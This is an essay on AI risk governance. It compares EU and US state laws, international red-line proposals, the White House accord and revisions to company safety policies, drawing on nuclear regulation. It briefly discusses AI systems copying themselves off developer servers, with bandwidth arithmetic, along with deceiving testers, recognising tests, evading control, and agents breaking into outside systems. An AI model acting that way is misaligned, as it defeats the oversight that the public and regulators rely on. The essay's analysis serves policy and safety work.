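Laws can bind developers that have made no voluntary commitments. Lawmakers can forbid an outcome, for instance by banning any release that carries too great a risk of mass death, or forbid particular AI behaviours or uses. They can also require developers to set and follow their own limits, or only to publish what they are doing. For catastrophic harm, European and American lawmakers have mostly chosen self-set limits and disclosure.

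### Uses the EU forbids

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain uses of AI, and its first bans have applied since February 2025. For example, a company may not build a facial recognition database by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet, or use AI to infer its employees' emotions at work. The fine for a breach can reach €35 million or 7 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

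These bans are close to red lines. Legislators fixed them in advance, and public authorities judge whether a company has complied. An inspector who finds emotion recognition software on the cameras in a call centre doesn't have to estimate how much harm it does. But some bans have exceptions. Police may use live facial recognition in public to search for a kidnapped child, and employers may infer emotions for medical or safety reasons.

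None of the bans covers loss of human control over an AI system or AI help with a biological weapon. The Act addresses those dangers through its duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", but it does not set a level at which such a risk becomes unacceptable.

### Limits that developers set under the EU code

A code of practice drafted by independent experts for the European Commission in 2025 asks each developer to choose that level. Signing is voluntary, and a developer may show in other ways that it complies with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

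Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the developer divides each systemic risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do. It must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Estimates of likelihood are optional. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that the developer has to define the tiers beforehand, because it then can't simply raise its tolerance when a release is due.

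If a risk is unacceptable, the developer cannot go ahead until it has dealt with that risk, for example by adding safeguards or restricting access. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand information, examine a model and have it recalled. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The code therefore contains a stopping rule, but the developer sets the level of risk that triggers it. One developer might set the limit at doubling a novice's chance of making a pathogen, and another at multiplying that chance by twenty. Both comply if they can justify their choices. The Commission could reject the justification for the looser limit, but it has no published figure to compare that limit with.

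### How American states define a catastrophe

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, and the three share a definition of catastrophic risk. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the Californian law, it is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

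- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The table compares the three laws with two earlier texts that went further.

| Text | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Ban on risky releases | Status |
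|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Yes, at "unreasonable risk" | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, original | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Yes, at "unreasonable risk" | Replaced in March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | No | In force from January 2027 |
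| Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | No | Mostly in force from January 2027 |

These figures set how severe a harm must be before a developer has to consider it, but they don't limit how likely that harm may be. The word "material" presumably excludes remote possibilities, but the laws don't define it. If one model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 51 people and another had a 1 in a million chance of killing 10 million, a lawyer could argue that only the first risk is material. Yet the expected number of deaths would be about 0.05 for the first model and 10 for the second, nearly 200 times as many.

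The exact figure of 50 doesn't seem to be based on any calculation. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version of SB 53 that set the cut-off at more than 100 people, and New York's original act used almost the same number.

Other parts of the definition matter more. The harm must come from a single incident, so an AI system that stole $10 million from each of 200 companies might not count, although the total would be $2 billion. The laws also exclude information that people could find in a similar form elsewhere, unless the other source is also a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model of the same broad kind. This sets a fixed baseline for marginal risk, because a developer can point to a textbook that contains the same instructions but not to a competitor's chatbot.

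### The ban New York removed

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a ban on releasing risky AI models in December 2025, then signed a bill removing it three months later. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could ask a court to order the developer to stop.

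Hochul had signed on condition that legislators amend the act, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original article with one that has no ban on risky releases, no yearly outside audit and no mention of court orders. It also cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

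The original ban might have been hard to enforce. "Unreasonable risk" is as open-ended as "adequate protection" in American nuclear law, but the NRC has detailed regulations and inspectors to make its standard specific. New York's attorney general would have had to persuade a judge that a model was too risky before anyone had misused it.

Under the definition of critical harm, deaths caused by a terrorist using a model counted against the developer only if the terrorist's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of the developer's activities. If "probable" means more likely than not, a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling a mass killing could have been outside the ban.

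The new article contains one outright ban. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it files a statement of its names, addresses and main owners and pays its share of the regulator's costs. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

### How company promises become enforceable

All three states require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. The framework must cover the developer's capability thresholds, safeguards and use of outside assessors. The developer chooses the thresholds, and none of the laws requires a threshold at which the developer would stop.

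A company that breaks its own framework can therefore face a fine. This makes voluntary commitments more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague. A company that has promised not to release a model with a risk above 1 in 100,000 would break the law by releasing one, but it could release the same model legally if it had promised only to "consider the risk carefully."

The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company the laws cover. Developers may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but California and New York exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An honest risk estimate would probably be exempt even if it turned out to be a hundred times too low.

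Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes it as the first state AI law to require independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk virtually identical to those of California and New York.

An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, would require each large developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would see unredacted documents and report whether the developer had substantially complied. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

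These rules on independence are strong, but the auditor assesses whether the developer followed its own framework, not how much risk the framework allows. If the framework permits a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe and the developer follows it, the auditor has to report that the developer complied.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The definition is narrow, because a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. If a break-in like those by AI agents in 2026 hurt nobody, it would have to qualify on other grounds, for example if it did more than $1 billion of damage or if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

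### International proposals

Scientists and campaigners have proposed limits that look much more like red lines. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on five. No AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
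- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The list covers both what a system does and what it can do. A system that could carry out a devastating cyberattack crosses the fourth line even if it never attacks anyone. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably crosses it, because OpenAI placed the model at its Critical level for cybersecurity. An equally capable system would probably cross it too, even if it only repaired flaws. The line on power-seeking concerns actions, so a capable system that does not seek power does not cross it.

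The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced it at the UN General Assembly with the support of more than 200 prominent people. It asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement, and left the choice of lines to them. The organisers' examples included AI control of nuclear weapons, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, and AI systems that impersonate people, copy themselves, or cannot be shut down immediately.

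The Paris Declaration of November 2026 is at best a partial answer. Its promise of shutdown mechanisms matches the last example, but it leaves safety standards to national authorities. CeSIA, the French group that criticised the declaration, helped organise the Global Call.

The UN has created forums to discuss AI, but none of them can ban anything. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence but may not prescribe policy. A year later the UN human rights chief was still calling for red lines.

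The United States and China have endorsed one narrow limit on AI. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, and there are no inspections to check that either country keeps to it.

### Whether anyone could detect a breach

The ban on self-copying looks easy to police, because a large model is a very large file. One with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second, sending out a copy takes

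8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 80,000 seconds,

or about 22 hours, which gives security staff time to notice. At 10 gigabits per second it takes 13 minutes. An inspector could check the limit and the traffic logs without knowing anything about the model's intentions.

A copy is much harder to detect once it has left the developer's computers, since it could be running on rented computers anywhere. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, a copy that the model made looks just like one that a person made. The rule also has to define copying. Developers routinely let an AI agent start other agents that run on the same model, and a regulator would have to specify whether this counts as copying and how much human approval it needs.

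The ban on help with weapons is harder to check. Before release, testers can compare what people can do with and without the model, but somebody has to decide how large an increase is "substantial". After release, checking depends largely on who runs the model. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that developers who control all access to a model can detect nearly all harmful actions if they use the best available monitoring. They could also give investigators a record of what an attacker asked.

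That record doesn't exist if the attacker runs an open-weight model at home. According to Casper, anyone can find about 15,000 models on the website Hugging Face that users have trained to stop refusing requests, and this training costs a few thousand dollars at most. A government could prohibit the release of such models, but it would usually have to seize the computer to learn that someone had used one to help make a weapon.

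Deception is a special case because a system that successfully misleads its testers appears to comply, as does a model that recognises tests, so more inspections of the same kind may not expose the deception.

### Judging conduct and judging probability

Compliance with a ban on conduct is usually easier to judge after the fact. If investigators find from the logs that a model copied itself to an outside server, they have established a breach, and the developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the event was unlikely.

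It is harder to say after a catastrophe whether a developer exceeded a limit on probability. Suppose its analysts had estimated a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, there was a 1 percent chance that their analysis was badly wrong, and the true risk in that case was 1 in 100. If a catastrophe happens in the first year, the chance that the analysis was wrong rises to

(0.01 × 0.01) ÷ (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001) = 0.91.

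The catastrophe is thus strong evidence against the estimate. But it isn't proof, and it doesn't show that the analysts were careless or dishonest.

A regulator can apply a limit on probability before anyone dies, by blocking a release whose estimated risk is too high. The limit also treats equally reckless developers alike. If two companies each take a 1 in 100 risk of losing control of a model and only one loses control, a ban on the loss of control itself punishes only that company.

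Punishment afterwards is also a weak deterrent to rare disasters. If a company expects to earn $1 billion from a release that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the fine would have to be at least

$1,000,000,000 ÷ 0.0001 = $10 trillion

to make the release a bad bet. No company could pay that, and after an extinction nobody would be left to collect it.

A ban on conduct can work in advance if it covers an earlier step. A government could forbid developers to give a model access to its own files, or to run it on a network without a working traffic limit, rather than forbid the escape itself. Inspectors can check compliance with both rules before anything goes wrong. But such bans protect only against routes to disaster that somebody has thought of, whereas a limit on total risk in principle covers the others too, if analysts can estimate them.

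### The White House accord

The American federal government has preferred voluntary measures. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it.

On 29 September Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

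Each company promised four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment and ensures that they don't hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they are "operating as intended".
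4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The promise about hacking is the closest thing to a red line in the accord because it names a behaviour. But the company decides which access it intended, and the accord sets no penalty if a model breaks into somebody's systems.

The outside auditors can tell the board committee that a control has failed, but the accord gives them no power to delay a release, fine the company or inform a regulator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The auditors also judge controls by whether they work as the company intended. If a company designs a monitor to catch 90 percent of attempts to misuse a model, and the monitor does so, it is operating as intended. The auditors are not asked to judge whether missing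 the other 10 percent is too much.

State law might give the accord some indirect force. A company that falsely told the public that an outside auditor had approved its controls could violate California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the ban would not penalize a company for openly ignoring the accord.

### Objections to binding limits

The White House objects to both state and international rules. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) notes that an executive order aimed at curbing state AI laws preceded New York's original act, and Cooley reports that by March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override such laws. The usual argument is that developers can't work under fifty different sets of rules, which would be a good reason for a single federal limit but not for having none. The argument is also weaker for catastrophic risk, since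 the three states define it in nearly the same way, although they differ on audits and reporting deadlines.

At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Opponents of binding limits also argue that a country which restrains its own developers will lose its lead to China. If they are right, the remedy would be an agreement that covers both countries. A government that rejects national limits because of foreign competitors will not accept that remedy if it also rejects international limits because of sovereignty. It could fairly reply that a treaty nobody can verify would restrain only the side that complied, so it matters a great deal whether inspectors can detect a breach.

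When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. This is a strong objection to using size to decide which models a law covers, but it would not apply to a limit on harm that covered models of every size. Newsom later signed SB 53, whose coverage also depends on training compute.

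Companies tend to object to uncertainty. Meta refused to sign the EU code in July 2025, complaining that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The complaint about uncertainty is stronger against New York's original ban, because a developer could not know in advance what risk a court would find unreasonable. A numerical limit would solve that problem, but the Frontier Model Forum, to which Meta belongs, considers risk too hard to estimate for now. Together, these objections would rule out almost any binding limit on risk, whether verbal or numerical. Neither is a good objection to a ban on specific conduct that an inspector can observe, such as running a frontier model without a limit on outgoing traffic.

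## Keeping thresholds from moving

Whoever sets a limit can usually change it. New York's legislators removed their ban on risky AI releases three months after the governor signed it, and AI companies have rewritten their own policies several times since 2023. Some of these changes were improvements. If nobody may revise a limit, mistakes in it can't be corrected. Ziosi and colleagues list a dynamic and iterative attitude as a principle of good risk management.

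Moving the goalposts means loosening a limit because it is about to take effect. Suppose a company has promised new safeguards for any model that solves more than 30 percent of a set of laboratory problems. Its next model solves 35 percent, and the company raises the figure to 40. The company is revising the limit on new evidence if a trial has shown that people with such a model do no better in a real laboratory than people without one, but it is moving the goalposts if the reason is that the safeguards are late. The new figure is the same in both cases, so outsiders have to judge from the circumstances.

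### How to tell the two apart

| | Suggests goalpost moving | Suggests revision on evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Just before a model would cross the limit | At a scheduled review, or after a new finding or an accident |
| Direction | Always looser | Sometimes looser, sometimes tighter |
| Stated evidence | Costs, delays or competitors | The size of the danger, or how well a test measures it |
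| Approval | By the people who want to release the model | By somebody who gains nothing from the release |

The timing of a change to a limit can mislead when considered by itself. A company studies an ability most closely when a model is about to reach the limit, so good evidence that the limit is wrong often arrives just when the company is tempted to loosen it.

The direction of change is more informative over a series of revisions than in a single one. If honest evidence were equally likely to justify tightening or loosening a limit, the chance that ten revisions in a row would all loosen it would be 1 in 1,024. But a company that deliberately set its first limits low should expect to loosen them more often than it tightens them.

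The evidence given for changing a threshold is usually the best guide to whether the change is justified. A trial in which a model fails to help novices is a reason to raise a capability threshold, because it suggests that the danger starts at a higher level of capability than people thought. A competitor's new product may make the limit more expensive to keep, or less useful, but it doesn't justify raising the threshold, because the company's own model is as dangerous as before.

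### Rewriting the trigger, the test or the safeguard

Most of the examples here come from Anthropic because it has published every version of its policy. Companies that publish less may have moved their limits more than Anthropic has.

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help. In October 2024 the company turned this trigger into a "checkpoint", at which it would only test the model further and speed up its preparations. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that it no longer thought such abilities, at the level it had first considered, needed the stronger safeguards. This reason concerns the danger, but the changelog includes no data to support it.

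Rewording a threshold can make it easier to cross in one respect and harder in another. In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covered significant help to, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing, and the damage had to go far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, damage comparable to COVID-19 has been enough, but the model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification. But a model that greatly speeds up a team's work and cannot replace a world-leading specialist could have crossed the old threshold and would not cross the new one.

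A company can also keep the trigger and change the test. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed testers do worse work. The reason is plausible, since a hurried test may miss a dangerous ability, but a company that merely wanted more freedom would have made the same change. Anthropic also dropped several specific requirements, such as a safety buffer meant to ensure that a model would still be below a threshold after a sixfold increase in effective training compute. It had found that nobody could predict abilities well enough to calculate the buffer.

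Tests that depend on expert judgment are easier to loosen without anyone noticing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, points out that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the tests behind that finding. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If two of three experts set a slightly higher standard for "world-leading" next year, the limit would move without any change to the policy.

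The third possibility is to weaken the safeguard. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which applies to models that could help make chemical or biological weapons. The standard had covered theft by any insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic first used the ASL-3 safeguards later that month, so the timing looks bad. Its reason does concern the danger, however. The company expected a flaw in its filters to give large numbers of users access to an unguarded model, and thought that the few employees able to steal the model added little to the risk. This argument isn't entirely convincing, because one thief who published the model would also give it to large numbers of users.

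### How a rising baseline compounds

The other two ways of loosening a limit depend on competitors. A developer can write an exception that applies when a competitor is less careful, or it can count only marginal risk and let the baseline rise with each new model on the market.

With a rising baseline, nobody has to change a word. Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, and every developer follows the rule that a release may add no more than 10 percent to the existing risk. The first release raises the risk to 1.1 times the original. The second developer measures its 10 percent from there, and so on. After ten releases the risk is

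1.1¹⁰ = 2.6

times the original, or about 1 in 39,000. It has doubled by the eighth release, and by the 25th it is almost eleven times the original. Five developers that each release two models a year would get there in two and a half years, and each could truthfully report that it had never added more than 10 percent.

A fixed baseline slows the rise in risk but doesn't stop it. If each release may add 10 percent of the original risk, ten releases double the risk instead of multiplying it by 2.6. Only a limit on total risk stops the increase. With a limit of 1.1 times the original risk, the first release would use up the whole allowance, and the next developer would have to reduce risk somewhere else before releasing anything.

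### Anthropic's promise to pause

The largest change to a company's limits came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

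Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons. The first is that the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. The second reason is a political climate hostile to regulation. The third is that a company acting alone may be unable to meet the requirements at the highest levels. RAND describes its top level of security for AI models, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

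Only the first of these concerns the danger, and it justifies improving the test rather than dropping the promise. The other two concern how hard the promise is to keep. Anthropic also says it chose to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. By the definition above, this was goalpost moving, though unusually open. The company could instead have defined the higher safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, which outsiders would have found much harder to criticise, but it rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

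Competition was a large part of the argument. Anthropic feared that less careful developers would set the pace if it paused, but it concedes that this had not yet happened in February, so it gave up the promise because of a forecast. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasts the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The comparison supports keeping the promise, because Odysseus had himself tied to the mast knowing that he would want to change course once he heard the Sirens.

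Critics reply that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was unconditional. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online post about the change, recalls that the company's employees never said the promise depended on what other companies did, and argues that the policy could easily have stated such a condition. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who set out the general case for if-then commitments in 2024, now considers the specific commitments an error and prefers aspirational goals. He may be right, but a company that abandons a promise when it becomes difficult makes its next promise less valuable, including to competitors who might have matched it.

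Anthropic's limit on AI research capabilities became less strict just as it started to matter. The old policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, a new policy replaced that threshold with the much higher one of doubling the rate of AI progress. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI's overall abilities, not the productivity of its researchers. Productivity would probably double first, since progress also depends on computing power, so Anthropic chose the looser reading.

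Anthropic's new policy has a separate trigger for AI systems that could commit sabotage, and the company had already begun to publish reports on that risk, so it did not simply drop its duties at the lower level. GovAI notes that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. Several of its other changes made the policy stricter (see the table).

| Date | Change to Anthropic's policy | Direction |
|---|---|---|
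| October 2024 | Self-copying becomes a checkpoint; longer interval between tests | Looser |
| October 2024 | New threshold for speeding up AI research | Tighter |
| March 2025 | New threshold for helping the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | No promise to pause regardless of competitors | Looser |
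| February 2026 | Risk reports every three to six months, some with outside review | Tighter |
| April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| May 2026 | New wording for the novel-weapons threshold | Mixed |

The tighter and looser changes are roughly equal in number, but since February 2026 the tighter ones have mostly concerned what Anthropic must report and who may review it, while the looser ones have concerned what the company may do. An outside reviewer can publish an objection to a risky model, whereas the old promise would have stopped Anthropic from training it.

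A company has less reason to move a threshold when passing it no longer forces the company to stop. Anthropic could have waited for clearer proof before announcing in November that it had met its automated research threshold. Under the old policy, that announcement might have required it to pause.

### OpenAI's exception and its later rules

OpenAI added its exception for competitors in April 2025. Its first framework, published in December 2023, had no such clause. OpenAI argues that if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, the risk to the world would already be higher, and OpenAI's own safeguards could do less to reduce it.

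The argument is sound for a terrorist who can switch to the other company's model. But OpenAI may use the exception as long as the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. An increase of 10 percent might well pass that test, and so might another 10 percent after that. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, but if the competitor loosens its own in response, OpenAI has room to loosen further.

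After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI tightened its rules, adding safety reviews before internal use and public release, and vetoes on training runs. These changes look like revisions based on evidence, because they followed an accident, made OpenAI's work slower and more expensive, and addressed the failure that had occurred.

However, the same company that added the vetoes can remove them. The incident also shows a weakness in waiting for evidence. Strong evidence that a limit is too loose often comes from an accident, and for the largest harms a company might not survive to learn from it. Evidence that a limit is too tight is much easier to collect, because every delayed product causes visible losses.

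### Revisions of the American nuclear goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took more than four years to settle its safety goals. It held two public workshops in 1981, published a proposal in February 1982, issued a revised version in 1983 for a two-year trial, and adopted the final text in August 1986. The NRC's history of these years describes what changed at each step.

Under the 1982 proposal, plants that already met the numerical goals would still have to consider any improvement that cost less than $1,000 for each person-rem of radiation it prevented (a person-rem is one rem received by one person). A $150,000 filter that spared the neighbours a total of 200 person-rem would be worth installing by this rule, because its benefit would be valued at $200,000.

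The 1983 version applied the rule mainly to plants that missed a goal. If a plant met all of them, nobody would do the calculation, and the filter would not be installed. The numerical goals hadn't changed, but a plant could now stop reducing risk once it met them.

In 1986 the NRC dropped the cost-benefit figure and the objective that a large-scale core melt should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. Its advisory committee had asked for greater attention to that objective a year earlier. The NRC instead promised a programme to give "reasonable assurance" that severe core damage would not happen at an American plant. Nobody can test a plant against that promise, although it sounds stricter than the old figure. But the NRC also adopted the stricter 10-mile area for the cancer objective and added a guideline on large releases that closely followed one the committee had proposed in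 April 1986. The core damage figure later returned as a surrogate for the health objectives.

None of this looks like moving the goalposts, mainly because no plant was about to break a limit. The NRC had ruled out using the goals in licensing during the trial. Its staff instead compared the goals with several past decisions and found them generally consistent, although the result depended on how they treated the uncertainties. AI companies could copy this trial by applying a proposed threshold to models they have already released, before it can delay anything. But because little was at stake for any plant, the episode is weak evidence that an open procedure can withstand pressure to loosen a limit.

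### Nuclear revisions under pressure

British and American regulators have been under much stronger pressure since 2025. In its corporate plan, the British regulator ONR (2026) refers to the government's "ambitious growth agenda" and a government review that called for a radical reset of nuclear regulation, but insists that safety remains paramount.

ONR's draft principles redefine the lower "objectives" as levels for directing inspectors' attention. ONR explains that inspectors should not seek further improvements once a plant meets them. The objectives thus become a stopping point, at least for inspectors, as in the American revision of 1983.

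The draft also raises some of these levels. For a person living near a site, the level rises from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year in normal operation. At ONR's figure of 5 percent per sievert, somebody who received the old dose would have had a yearly risk of

0.00002 × 0.05 = 0.000001, or 1 in 1,000,000,

and at the new dose it is

0.0001 × 0.05 = 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000.

The old level was 1 in 1,000,000, the boundary below which British regulators call a risk broadly acceptable. The new level is five times higher, but ONR still gives 1 in 1,000,000 as the boundary and still describes the focus levels as marking it.

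ONR defends the new level by citing the accuracy of practical dose measurements and the doses around existing and modern sites. These are sensible reasons not to spend effort on tiny doses, and 0.1 mSv is a small fraction of what people receive each year from natural radiation. But they concern the use of inspectors' time and are not evidence that radiation is less harmful. ONR has also proposed the change without waiting for the findings of the expert panel on tolerable risk.

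In May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its rules within 18 months. He told it to reconsider the principle of keeping radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, as well as the underlying assumption that risk rises in proportion to dose, however small. The NRC's proposal of July 2026 would replace the principle, but it does not treat low doses as categorically safe.

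Open procedure has therefore changed the details of these revisions more than their direction. American rulemaking required the NRC to give reasons in public, and the claim that low doses are safe was harder to defend than the claim that the old principle was too subjective. ONR gave the public eight weeks to comment (ONR, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026) and published the old and new values side by side. Critics can easily see the loosening and check the arithmetic above, but neither step gives them the power to stop it.

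### Change logs and delays

The easiest remedy is to publish a change log. Anthropic does this, but its log is least informative where readers need it most. The May 2025 entry has a paragraph on one amended footnote, while in the February 2026 entry Anthropic describes the new version as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to a separate post. Anthropic also provides marked-up comparisons with the previous text for several minor updates but not for the rewrite, though a mark-up of a complete rewrite would be hard to read.

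A better log would list every duty that the company has removed or weakened, give the evidence, and record whether any existing or planned model would have broken the old rule. The last item would help in cases like Claude Mythos. According to *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, the company missed its February policy's deadline for publishing how this model affected its risk assessment. Anthropic revised its rules on such updates in May, and readers shouldn't have to work out for themselves whether the new rule would have excused the alleged lapse.

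California already requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change their frameworks, but gives them 30 days to do it. A company can therefore loosen a limit, release a model under the new one, and explain the change afterwards. Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, which may mean no advance notice.

Delaying when a looser limit takes effect would remove much of the benefit of a last-minute change. Under one such rule, companies could tighten limits immediately but would have to wait six months for a looser limit to apply. If a company raised a threshold in May because it expected to cross it in June, it would still have to meet the old one until November. Under this rule, Anthropic's promise to pause would have lasted until late August 2026. METR found it plausible that the company's mid-July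 models had already passed the automated research threshold, so Anthropic might have had to pause.

The delay also keeps a mistaken limit in place for six more months, which may hold back a harmless model. A regulator could waive the delay when the evidence is clear. The delay does little to stop a company that plans ahead, because the company can loosen a limit a year before it expects to reach it. Applying the old limit to any model whose training began before the change would help with this.

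### Outside approval

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board is more independent than the managers who want to release a model, but it has duties to the company's investors. The trust can object to a change, but the policy does not give it a veto.

Nuclear operators in the United States may alter a plant without the NRC's approval only if, among other conditions, the change causes no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents. An AI regulator could similarly let companies correct a test or clarify a definition on their own, but require approval before they raise a threshold or remove a safeguard. It would have to consider the combined effect of small changes, because ten "minimal" increases of 10 percent each would multiply the risk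 by 2.6.

Requiring outside approval keeps a company from weakening a limit on its own, but the government can still weaken it. A president ordered the NRC, despite its independence, to reconsider a principle it had applied for decades. Legislators can make this harder by writing the limit into law, although New York's experience shows they can also repeal it quickly.

Even a perfect approval process covers only a policy's text, so a company could still change how it applies a threshold. In a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post criticizing the 2024 revision, one reader complains that a later evaluation report treated a threshold from Anthropic's first policy as only a "yellow line", or early warning. A reply calls this a difference in terminology. Somebody has to examine the tests themselves to settle such a dispute.

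### Peer inspection

The American nuclear industry has an organisation for this, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies visits each plant, watches the operators at work and grades the plant. The other companies' chief executives learn the grades, but the public doesn't. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a plant with a bad grade pays more.

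Peer inspectors are better placed than most people outside the industry to notice a standard slipping. An engineer who runs a similar plant knows what a well-kept control room looks like and which excuses are weak. In AI, someone who has tested models for a competitor could tell whether a company had given its testers too little time or interpreted "world-leading specialist" more strictly than the year before.

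However, INPO has depended on the regulator's enforcement power. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner had not solved the problems. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's criticism became effective once the plant needed the NRC's approval to restart. Senior executives left soon after INPO told the owner's board that the recovery plan was inadequate.

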